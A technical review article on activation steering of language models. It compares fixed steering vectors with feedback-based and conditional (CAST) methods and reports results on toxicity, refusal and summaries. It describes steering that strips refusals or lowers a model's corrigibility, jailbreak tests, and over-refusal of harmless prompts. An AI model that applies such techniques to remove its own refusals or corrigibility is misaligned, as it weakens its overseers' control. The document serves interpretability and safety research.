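# Fixed steering vectors compared with feedback and state-dependent activation steering

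## Steering vectors and the difference between open and closed loops

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights, the parameters learned in training. Researchers have used it to make models less toxic, more truthful, or more or less willing to refuse a request. The simplest version adds the same vector to the model's internal state at every token (a word or piece of a word). Newer versions measure something in the model and use the result to decide whether to steer and how strongly. Several of them use methods from control engineering, the field behind thermostats and autopilots. Papers tend to call these newer versions "closed-loop" or "feedback" steering, but they don't all use the terms in the same way, which makes it hard to tell whether a reported improvement comes from feedback.

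### From activations to a steering vector

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In GPT-2-XL, a small older model, the list has 1,600 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, write one layer as two additions:

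x_mid = x(k) + Attention(x(k) for this token and all earlier ones)

x(k+1) = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP is a small network that works on one token at a time. Each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it, so researchers call this vector the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an *activation*. The activations form a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers running upwards. Information flows only up and to the right. At the top, the model converts the last token's activation into probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token and appends it to the text, which adds a new column to the grid.

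Steering changes some of a model's activations. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced Activation Addition. They ran a model separately on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations of an unrelated prompt at the same layer. When they steered GPT-2-XL at the best layer with a vector built from the word "weddings", more than 90% of its completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without steering.

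A single pair of prompts is a noisy source, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more ways than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair holds the same multiple-choice question twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer. With N pairs, and a(·) for the activation at the answer letter:

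v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, answer without it)]

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the method is called *difference in means*. It also works without paired prompts. For example, Nguyen and colleagues subtract the mean activation on harmful prompts from the mean on harmless ones. The method requires no training, and Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

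When the model runs, the method replaces each activation x after the prompt with

x' = x + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the answer showing corrigibility (willingness to let people change the model) was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1.

The value of α means little unless one also knows how long v is. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), the vectors keep their natural length, so the same α gives a larger push for a concept whose two means lie further apart. Scaling v to length 1 removes the ambiguity and makes the effect easy to work out. The projection v·x, a reading of how strongly the activation already represents the behaviour, becomes

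v·x' = v·x + α

because v·v = 1. Fixed steering therefore raises the projection by exactly α, whether it stood at −2 or at 9. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this as a major limitation: nothing in the formula depends on how much of the behaviour is already present. Nor does an equal shift in projection mean an equal change in the text, since, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the effect on the output also depends on the activation and on what the later layers do with it.

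### A timer, a weather-set boiler and a thermostat

In *open-loop* control, the action follows a plan set in advance. For example, a timer with no sensor runs a house's boiler from six to eight every morning, whether it is January or May.

A weather-set boiler has a thermometer on the outside wall and heats the water more on cold days. Its action varies, but no amount of heating changes what the outdoor thermometer shows. If somebody leaves a window open, the boiler carries on as before. A steering rule of this kind is a *feedforward condition*: it looks at the input, chooses an action, and never measures what the action did. (Some engineers file this under open loop too. Keeping it apart is useful here, because a rule that inspects the prompt can do things that a constant push can't.)

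A thermostat's sensor is in the room that the furnace heats. As the furnace warms the room, the reading rises until the thermostat shuts the furnace off. The loop is *closed* because the furnace affects the measurement that controls it. The temperature set on the dial is the setpoint, and the setpoint minus the reading is the error.

A textbook chapter, *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, uses a car's cruise control to compare open-loop and closed-loop control. On a level road, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, so an open-loop controller sets 6.5 degrees to reach exactly 65 mph. A 1% slope then slows the car by 5 mph. If the controller instead reads the speedometer and sets the throttle to ten times the error (the target speed minus the actual speed), the same slope slows the car by only about 0.05 mph, a hundredfold improvement. But even on a level road, the car now settles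 near 64.4 mph, because with no error there would be no throttle. This remaining gap is called the steady-state error. A higher gain (the number that multiplies the error) shrinks it, but in a real system with delays, too much gain can make the response worse or even unstable, as when a public-address system squeals. Feedback therefore corrects for hills that nobody planned for, but it requires a sensor and can introduce instability.

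Three questions place a steering method on this map:

1. Does the push depend on the activation at hand?
2. Does the method measure the state again after the push, and act on the new reading?
3. Does the controller keep a record of past error?

Contrastive activation addition adds a fixed vector without reading the current activation, measuring again afterwards, or keeping a record. A rule can read the current activation and steer accordingly, but it uses feedback only if it measures again after acting. A simple thermostat measures again but keeps no record of past readings, so it can't distinguish a passing draught from a window that has been open for an hour.

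A practical way to settle doubtful cases is to change one push by hand, leave the rest of the method alone, and see whether any later push changes. If one does, the loop is closed. For example, a thermostat will run the furnace longer after someone switches it off for an hour, while a timer will deliver the same heating on Wednesday even if Tuesday's was skipped.

### Where a loop can close

In a language model, "later" can refer to a later prompt among those used to build the vectors, a later layer, or a later position in the text, because steering can repeat across any of these.

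Nguyen and colleagues' PID Steering closes its loop during calibration, when it builds one vector per layer from a set of training prompts. The sequential version steers the activations at one layer, runs them on to the next, measures how far their average still is from the target average, and computes the next vector from that error. The PID formula also uses past errors and the latest change in the error. This is a loop because each correction changes the error used to compute the next one. By the time a user types a prompt, the vectors are fixed, so changing the one at layer 5 would not change the one at layer 6. A non-sequential version measures all its errors on unsteered activations, and I can't find a loop in it even during calibration.

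Nguyen and colleagues call their design closed-loop, while Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, call it effectively open-loop because its control signals are computed offline. "Closed-loop" is accurate for the average training prompt, which gets feedback. The user's prompt gets none, so Skifstad and colleagues are right if the question is whether steering adapts to a live prompt.

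The paper's own method, A-LQR, closes a loop over layers within one forward pass. At each layer, it subtracts the projection of the current activation from that layer's setpoint and pushes the activation in proportion to the error. The transformer then processes the pushed activation, and the next layer's correction starts from the result. The gains are computed offline, but the loop is still closed because each push depends on the current activation.

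The last place a loop can close is the generated text. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) keep the size of the push constant and vary which tokens receive it. Their controller, CLABS, compares the projection at each new token with a setpoint, keeps a running average of recent errors, and makes steering more likely when the error is large or has persisted. A simpler gate, CFP, steers whenever the projection is at or below a threshold and keeps no record of past errors. Eshraghi and colleagues call only CLABS "closed-loop", but CFP also closes a loop if the test is whether changing one push can change later ones. An earlier push can change the text, which can change the later projections that determine whether CFP steers.

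Both gates read and push at the same single layer, so this feedback travels only through the generated text. In the grid, a push at that layer can alter cells higher up, in the same column and in columns to the right. It can't directly alter the same layer at the next token, because that activation depends only on the layers below. Instead, the push shifts the probabilities, a different token comes out, and that token enters the next column at the bottom.

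### A model that reads its own text

One could argue that all steering of generated text is closed-loop, because every language model takes its own earlier output as input. This feedback exists whether or not the steering method uses it.

The best example comes from McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while adding a constant vector for an unrelated topic at every generated token. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered towards "body positions", it began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, and each of four smaller models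 did so in under 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

Something in that system corrects an error, and the text already written seems to be most of the trigger. When the researchers gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The steered model restarted in 2 to 3% of cases, with about half succeeding. (Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain: the presence of recent on-topic text accounted for only about half of the improvement.)

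But the vector was the same before, during and after the restart. Similarly, a house might have a boiler that runs on a timer and a resident who opens the window when it gets too warm. The house contains feedback, but the heating control is still open-loop. Here, "open-loop" and "closed-loop" describe the controller that sets the push, so fixed steering is open-loop however much the model reacts to its own words. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes the same distinction in robotics. It describes a constant steering coefficient as open-loop because the coefficient doesn't adapt to the changing environment, and closes the loop by computing the error in a quantity such as height at every time step.

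If a steered model gets back on course, the model may have corrected itself, so the recovery doesn't prove that the steering adapted. For the same reason, a fixed steering vector may not have a constant effect over a long answer.

### What the experiments measure

Most steering experiments report one number for how far the behaviour moved and several for what the move cost.

The usual test for toxicity is RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for the model to continue. A classifier then scores the continuations. Turner and colleagues used the Perspective API, an online scoring service, while Nguyen and colleagues and Skifstad and colleagues used classifiers based on RoBERTa, a smaller language model. Nguyen and colleagues found that 4.17% of unsteered Gemma-2-2B's continuations were toxic according to their classifier, but 13.42% were toxic according to a language model acting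 as judge. Toxicity rates are therefore comparable only when they come from the same scorer.

*Perplexity* measures how improbable a language model finds a text. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token in turn. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Papers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to measure the steered model's perplexity on fixed text, such as Wikipedia sentences, to see whether steering has damaged its predictions. The other is to have a separate model score the steered model's output, to see whether it still reads like ordinary text. Scores of the second kind aren't comparable between papers, even when the scorer is the same. With Mistral-7B as the scorer, Nguyen and colleagues report 6.68 for unsteered Gemma-2-2B, while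 Skifstad and colleagues report 8.95.

A poor text can have low perplexity, because a phrase repeated over and over is very predictable. *Distinct-n* helps detect this repetition by dividing the number of different n-token sequences in a text by the total number of n-token sequences, so a low value indicates repetition. Measures such as rep-3 track repeated three-token sequences directly, so a high value indicates more repetition.

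MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from science to the humanities, used to check that the model keeps its knowledge when steered. Panickssery and colleagues report the average probability of the correct answer on a sample of the questions, whereas Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy after showing the model five worked examples, so their MMLU scores measure different quantities.

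A *judged win rate* is the percentage of comparisons in which another language model picks the steered answer over the unsteered one, so a rate above 50% favours steering. Eshraghi and colleagues used two judges and randomised the order of the answers. When CLABS steered about a fifth of the tokens, GPT-5-mini picked the steered answer 52.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 56.4% of the time. This difference of nearly four points comes from the judges, not the steering.

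## What goes wrong when the same vector is added everywhere

With v scaled to length 1, fixed steering raises every projection by the same α. The usual argument against it runs as follows:

1. Inputs start at different projections.
2. A constant push moves all of them by the same amount.
3. Pushing an activation further than it needs to go makes the text worse.
4. So when inputs differ enough, a single strength pushes some of them too little or others too far.

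Take three inputs with projections of −2, 1 and 4, and suppose the behaviour appears once the projection reaches 3.

| Starting projection | Pushed only as needed | Constant push of 5 | Constant push of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 (push of 5) | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 (push of 2) | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 (no push) | 9 | 6 |
| **Total push** | **7** | **15** | **6** |

The smallest constant push that works for all three inputs is 5, because the input at −2 needs that much. The other two together then get 8 units more than they need. A constant push of 2 uses less in total than pushing each input as needed, but it leaves the first input at 0. Adding a fourth input at −10 would raise the constant to 13 for every input. The waste comes from how widely the inputs are spread.

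The example relies on generous assumptions: the threshold is known, it is the same for every input, and crossing it always produces the behaviour. Some of the evidence against fixed steering is also evidence against these assumptions.

### Where inputs start

Researchers can check whether inputs start in different places by projecting their activations onto the steering direction and looking at the spread. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did this with Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. They rescaled each set so that activations averaged 1 on answers with the behaviour and −1 on answers without it. The activations clustered tightly around those two points for behaviours that steered well, but for behaviours that steered badly they spread widely and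 the two groups overlapped.

So inputs do differ, and they differ most where fixed steering works worst. (The researchers recorded these activations after appending an answer to each question, so the spread among live prompts could be larger or smaller.)

The starting point also matters in open-ended writing. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) describes steering continuations of *Typhoon*, Joseph Conrad's novella about a steamer in a storm, along a direction from calm passages to stormy ones. Steering from calm into the storm was easy, but steering back to calm was harder. The gap between the average projections of calm and stormy passages is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain the difference.

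### Equal pushes, unequal effects

Adding the same vector v shifts every activation equally, but normalisation then makes the shifts unequal. Before each attention and MLP step, a normalisation layer rescales the activation to a standard size. Suppose two activations have lengths 10 and 50, and both start at right angles to v. Adding 5 units along v turns the first by about 27 degrees and the second by about 6. After rescaling to length 1, their projections onto v are 0.45 and 0.10, so the attention and MLP steps receive a much larger component along v in the first case.

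Activation sizes can differ greatly between models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), uses strengths up to 5,000 for a Gemma model but only up to 500 for a Qwen model, whose activations at the steered layer are smaller. The *Typhoon* experiments account for this by setting the strength as a fraction of the average activation length at each layer, from 0.05 to 0.5, but this does not correct for differences between tokens.

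Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) show in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as the steering strength α keeps increasing, the steering vector outweighs everything else in the activation. Because of normalisation, the model's next-token probabilities then approach values that depend only on the normalised vector, not on the prompt.

For ordinary strengths they use a much simpler model. Each context has one activation, a single matrix turns it into token scores, and training has fitted the next-token probabilities perfectly. The steering vector is a difference in means. Each token z then has a number M(z), which is its average log-probability in the contexts that show the target concept minus its average log-probability in the contexts that don't. Working through their definitions, steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM(z)) and rescales the results so that they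 sum to 1:

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z') e^(αM(z'))

A token becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average M of the tokens the model would currently produce. But stronger steering raises that average until it exceeds the M of nearly every token. Most tokens that gain from steering therefore become more likely at first and then less likely, while only those with the highest M keep rising.

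In an invented example, a model steered towards joy must complete "I feel" with "ecstatic" (M = 2), "happy" (M = 1) or "tired" (M = 0).

| | ecstatic | happy | tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a gloomy paragraph, α = 0 | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| After a gloomy paragraph, α = 2 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| After a cheerful paragraph, α = 0 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| After a cheerful paragraph, α = 2 | 61% | 33% | 6% |

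"Happy" peaks at a strength of about 2.2 after the gloomy paragraph but at about 0.8 after the cheerful one, where a strength of 2 is well past the peak. No single strength is right for both paragraphs if the desired tone is "happy". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the peak depends on the context and suggest choosing the strength to suit the prompt.

They then looked for these patterns in 11 real language models and 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. Most of the tokens they tracked did rise and then fall. The share of responses showing the concept, as judged by another language model, mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. In some exceptions, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the output degenerated. The agreement is encouraging because the theory is so simple. It treats concepts as separate sets of words and allows only one concept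 per context, which the researchers call unrealistic.

### What extra strength costs

Under the same theory, cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) rises with α² near α = 0. Each context contributes to the rise in proportion to the variance of M among its likely next tokens. If the three inputs in the first example had equal variance, and the pushes were small enough for the formula to apply, the constant push of 5 would raise their total cross-entropy by 3 × 25 = 75 arbitrary units. Pushing only as needed would raise it by 25 + 4 + 0 = 29. The constant method applies about 2.1 times as much total push but raises cross-entropy about 2.6 times as much, because the rise depends on the square of each push.

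Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. It rose in this way at steering strengths near zero and levelled off at large strengths, where the output hardly depends on the prompt.

However, a rise in cross-entropy doesn't show that the steered text is bad. If a model already predicts ordinary text perfectly, any steering that changes its probabilities will raise its cross-entropy on that text, even if the steering does exactly what the user wanted.

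Experiments on summaries are a better test. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered thirteen models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers while fixed vectors pushed the topic, sentiment, toxicity or readability of the summary. To check their automatic measures, the researchers had GPT-5-mini score 250 summaries from 0 to 1 at each strength. These are the scores for steering towards simpler language:

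| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

In the table, the summaries get no simpler once the steering strength reaches 0.5. Tripling the strength to 1.5 lowers fluency from 0.99 to 0.69, which is good evidence that excess steering does harm. But a moderate excess does very little harm. At a strength of 1, twice what was needed, faithfulness is unchanged and fluency is down by only 0.06. The input that ends at 9 in the first example is therefore worse off only if 9 is beyond the range that the model tolerates, and larger models tolerated more steering.

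As steering strength increased, the models began to invent details. For example, one news article described how the airline Finnair had to backtrack after claiming that it didn't fly over Ukraine. A small Llama model steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5 wrote that people had praised the airline for reassuring its passengers. At higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the steering direction. Toxicity was the worst case because the vector had little effect below a strength of about 2, and by then the quality of the text was already deteriorating.

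Steering too strongly also causes problems with other kinds of steering vector. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) builds its vectors from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate components. As steering strength increased, the number of successfully revised answers rose to a single peak and then fell. In some settings the researchers chose a strength away from the peak because the peak strength had worse side effects.

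To test whether the extra push is wasted, Braun and colleagues also generated a set of summaries in which they steered a token only if its projection hadn't yet passed the average of the positive training examples. If pushing beyond that point does nothing useful, skipping it should improve quality without weakening control. In Gemma 4B, this held for the sentiment of chat summaries, where text degradation fell by 0.1 on their scale and the effect on sentiment stayed the same. For the readability of scientific summaries, though, the effect fell by 0.41 (with a spread of 0.3) and degradation by only 0.08 (with a spread of 0.2). Pushing beyond the average probably still had a useful effect there, which would make the average a poor target.

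### Inputs that move the wrong way

Besides pushing some inputs too strongly or too weakly in the right direction, a fixed vector pushes others in the wrong direction.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure this input by input, using 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer showing the behaviour, subtracted its score for the other answer, and fitted a line to this difference across seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A positive slope means the vector works as intended on that question. The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half were negative.

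Part of the variation depended on whether the answer showing the behaviour was labelled "A" or "B", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data. Questions about corrigibility were easier to steer when that answer was B, while questions about self-awareness were easier when it was A. Datasets that steered badly in one model also tended to steer badly in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77), which suggests that poor steering comes mostly from the behaviours and the questions.

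In the 36 datasets mentioned earlier, Braun and colleagues found that about a third of inputs moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. They count any decrease, however small, so the model may still have given the same answer to many of these inputs. They also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, adding instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but none of the seven was clearly more reliable than the rest.

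Both studies use multiple-choice questions and older models, so the percentages may not carry over to current models writing long answers. Choosing a better strength would not help with inputs where a positive push lowers the probability of the behaviour, because a larger push will usually lower it further.

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) examines whether strength is the main problem. A single vector averages the differences between many pairs of activations. It could fail because those differences vary widely in length, so that inputs need different steering strengths, or because they point in different directions. Braun found that the lengths clustered about as tightly around their average in datasets where steering worked well as in those where it worked badly, but the directions agreed much less in the latter.

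Differences that point in opposing directions partly cancel when averaged, which leaves a short steering vector. The typical individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. By this rough measure, about half of a typical difference lies along the steering direction in the most steerable datasets, and less than a quarter in the least steerable. Changing the steering strength cannot supply the rest, because it points in other directions.

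This is the most serious objection to blaming every failure on constant strength. I don't think it rules strength out as a cause, because the length of a difference measures how far apart two answers to one question are, not where the model starts before it answers. The distance from "no" to "yes" could be the same for two inputs even if the model starts halfway to "yes" on one of them. But a method that varies only the strength can at best fix overshooting and undershooting, because it still uses the wrong direction.

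### Why people still use fixed vectors

Steering with a fixed vector takes one addition per token at the chosen layer and uses no room in the prompt. It also needs little data. In Braun's experiments, 150 pairs produced nearly the same vector as 500 pairs in most datasets.

Fixed vectors are also easy to audit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds one vector at one layer to every token and always picks the most likely next token, so any difference between two outputs must come from the steering strength. A run at strength zero serves as a control. If a method adjusts its steering during generation, an auditor would also need a record of what it measured and did at each step.

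A fixed vector also avoids detection errors, although it may distort answers to harmless questions. A method that steers selectively has to detect when to steer, and it can leave a harmful question unsteered if its classifier mislabels the prompt.

The main reply to the three-input example is that people tune the strength before using it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) first tries five strengths at each of two layers on five questions. It keeps the combination that expresses the trait most strongly with an average coherence of at least 75, then refines the strength in steps of 0.1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the output starts to degenerate, then searching below it for the strongest effect within a set limit on quality loss. *Playing Devil's Advocate* tunes on one half of the questions and tests mainly on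 the other, since using the same questions for both would inflate the results.

Vectors also differ in how strongly they act, so a strength of 1 may move one trait twice as far as another. Tuning can correct for this. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) finds the range over which each vector works, say −0.8 to 1.3, and maps it to −1 to 1.

The search can take a lot of computation. The *Typhoon* experiments tested 224 configurations and generated 4,480 passages. Calculating the best strengths directly is also difficult. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports an attempt to do this for four values at once by assuming that the effect grows in proportion to the steering strength. The formula gave absurdly large strengths because that assumption fails at strengths high enough to steer the model.

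A more basic limit is that tuning works on averages. If four responses score 95 for coherence and a fifth scores 20, the average is 80, which passes a threshold of 75 even though the fifth response is incoherent. If that input needed weaker steering and another needed stronger steering, no single strength will suit both.

Adding a prompt can sometimes reduce the push that every input needs. In Gemma 12B, Braun and colleagues needed a steering strength of about 1.5 to shift the sentiment of summaries by about 0.5. When they also prompted the model for that sentiment, a strength of 0.5 produced the same shift. Another option is to apply a constant push only to the first few tokens of the answer. Neither option requires measuring the model's activations while it runs.

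## Steering only when the input falls in a chosen category

Adding a refusal vector for every prompt makes a model refuse nearly everything. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B, a small chat model. The model refused all of the harmful test prompts but also 96% of the harmless ones, and it wouldn't name two countries that use the euro. The paper's method, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), checks the prompt first and adds the vector only if the prompt falls in a chosen category, such as harmful requests.

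### How CAST decides

CAST uses two vectors. The *behaviour vector* v is an ordinary steering vector, here for refusal. The *condition vector* c represents a category of prompts and is used only to detect whether a prompt belongs to it.

For the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant replies to make 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the activations over the opening words of the replies. For the condition vector, they used 4,050 harmful prompts written by a language model and as many harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Here they averaged over every token of the prompt. For both vectors, they centred the activations and took the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. If the two groups lie far apart, that direction runs roughly from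 one to the other.

When the model runs, CAST replaces each activation x at the steered layers with

x' = x + f(s)·αv

Here s is a similarity score that CAST computes from the prompt, and f(s) is 1 if the score falls on the chosen side of a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The score is the cosine similarity (the dot product divided by both lengths) between the prompt's activation h and the part of h that lies along c. Working through the definition gives

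s = |c·h| / (|c| |h|)

The absolute value means that an activation pointing along c and one pointing the opposite way get the same score. The chosen category can therefore score higher or lower than everything else, depending on the model. (In practice Lee and colleagues first pass the projected part through a tanh function, which squashes large entries, so the formula is approximate.)

CAST checks the condition in an early layer and adds v in later ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, it checks at layer 7 and adds v between layers 15 and 24. It checks only once, while the model processes the prompt, and if the condition holds, it adds v at every later token. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST's public code as a baseline, describes the same timing.

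### Choosing the layer, threshold and direction

A grid search tries combinations of layer, threshold and direction of comparison on the training prompts and keeps the one with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Lee and colleagues chose the strength and layers of the behaviour vector by hand.

The best settings differ widely between models. The condition for detecting harmful prompts is a score below 0.048 at layer 7 in Hermes 2 Pro but above 0.558 at layer 2 in Zephyr Beta, so a threshold chosen for one model can't be reused for another. Lee and colleagues say they search only the first half of the layers, but their setting for Danube 3 Chat uses layer 15 of 24.

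Prompts inside and outside the chosen category can score close to the threshold. *CAST*, an online demonstration by Lee, Padhi and colleagues, makes Hermes 2 Pro refuse legal questions when the score at layer 7 is below 0.038. (The code calls this comparison "larger" because the threshold is larger than the score.) Four legal prompts scored between 0.0296 and 0.0352, and four ordinary ones between 0.0394 and 0.0416. All eight fell on the correct side, but a request for a short story about a dog was only 0.0014 above the threshold. In the search, this setting had an F1 of 0.829, or about 41 errors for every 100 legal prompts it caught.

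### Combining conditions

Lee and colleagues also built condition vectors for narrower categories. They had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary instructions to include sexual content, legal opinion, hate speech, crime planning or health, while keeping a similar sentence structure. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law". Keeping the structure similar makes a detector rely more on topic.

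These conditions can be combined using logical operators. One rule might make the model refuse a prompt that matches hate speech *or* legal opinion, with a separate layer and threshold for each. Adding conditions to such a rule increases false alarms. If five conditions each fire wrongly on 2% of harmless prompts, independently of one another, the rule would fire wrongly on nearly 10%. Another rule can remove refusals from a category by subtracting the refusal vector. Lee and colleagues found that rules for adding and removing refusals can interfere with each other.

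Flipping the comparison steers the model on every input outside the category. A health assistant could then refuse any prompt that doesn't look like a health question. This also worked on topics absent from the training prompts, such as gambling and malware. It worked better when the permitted category was distinctive. For example, a model restricted to hate speech refused other topics more reliably than one restricted to legal opinion. With the comparison flipped, a health question that the detector fails to recognise gets a refusal.

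### Refusal rates in the original tests

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful questions from Sorry-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and 500 harmless Alpaca instructions. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, constant push | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, constant push | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
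| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

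CAST keeps most of the extra refusals of harmful prompts and avoids nearly all the unwanted refusals of harmless ones. But a detector could score well on this test without recognising harm, by telling the two collections of prompts apart. A language model wrote the harmful training prompts as variations on Sorry-Bench questions, and the harmless prompts came from Alpaca in both training and testing.

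The criterion for a refusal is also loose. A response counts if a classifier labels it a refusal or if it contains any phrase on a list that includes "illegal", "harmful" and "consequences". A response that answers a dangerous question and adds a warning can therefore count as a refusal.

### Later tests on harder prompts

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested CAST on prompts much closer to the boundary. For each of four models, they started from 50 harmful requests that the model had actually answered. A language model then wrote 19 variants of each request, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours kept the structure of the request but asked for something innocent, and five reused its harmful words in an innocent question. These are the refusal percentages:

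| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, constant push | Harmful, CAST | Neighbours, unsteered | Neighbours, constant push | Neighbours, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1 | 95.6 | 82.5 | 1.4 | 33.2 | 17.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 | 89.9 | 67.5 | 0.8 | 36.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 | 88.4 | 81.5 | 2.9 | 52.2 | 29.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 87.1 | 58.5 | 1.2 | 71.6 | 23.2 |

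CAST still refuses far fewer harmless prompts than constant steering, but it now refuses 9% to 29% of them, compared with 2% to 7% in the original tests. In Llama, most of the extra refusals came from neighbours with the same structure, and in Gemma from neighbours with the same words. A general knowledge test would not have revealed the problem, since Llama's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points.

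*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse failure, in which three models steered with CAST scored 0% on two sets of maths problems. Without steering, they scored between 44% and 96%. The paper attributes this to CAST mistaking maths problems for malicious prompts. CAST was also uneven against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it stopped every attack of one type but only 25% of another, and the unsteered model also stopped 25% of that second type.

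Sheng and colleagues tested CAST as a rival to their own method, as does *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), and both report beating it. The maths result probably reflects their particular setup. MMLU includes maths questions, and none of the four models that Canesse and colleagues tested lost more than 3.5 points on it with CAST. Different harmless training examples might have prevented the failure. (How detectors behave on unfamiliar inputs is a wider problem.)

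In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) added a CAST-style condition to several other steering methods. The condition reduced but did not eliminate side effects for most of the behaviours they steered, and it did worse on bias.

### How the detector's errors limit the whole system

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 100 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. Its detector flags 80% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones.

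| | Steered | Not steered |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 80 | 20 |
| **Harmless** | 50 | 950 |

Suppose the model refuses 90% of prompts when steered, and 30% of harmful prompts and no harmless ones when not steered. It then refuses 78 harmful prompts (72 that the detector caught and 6 that it missed) and 45 harmless ones.

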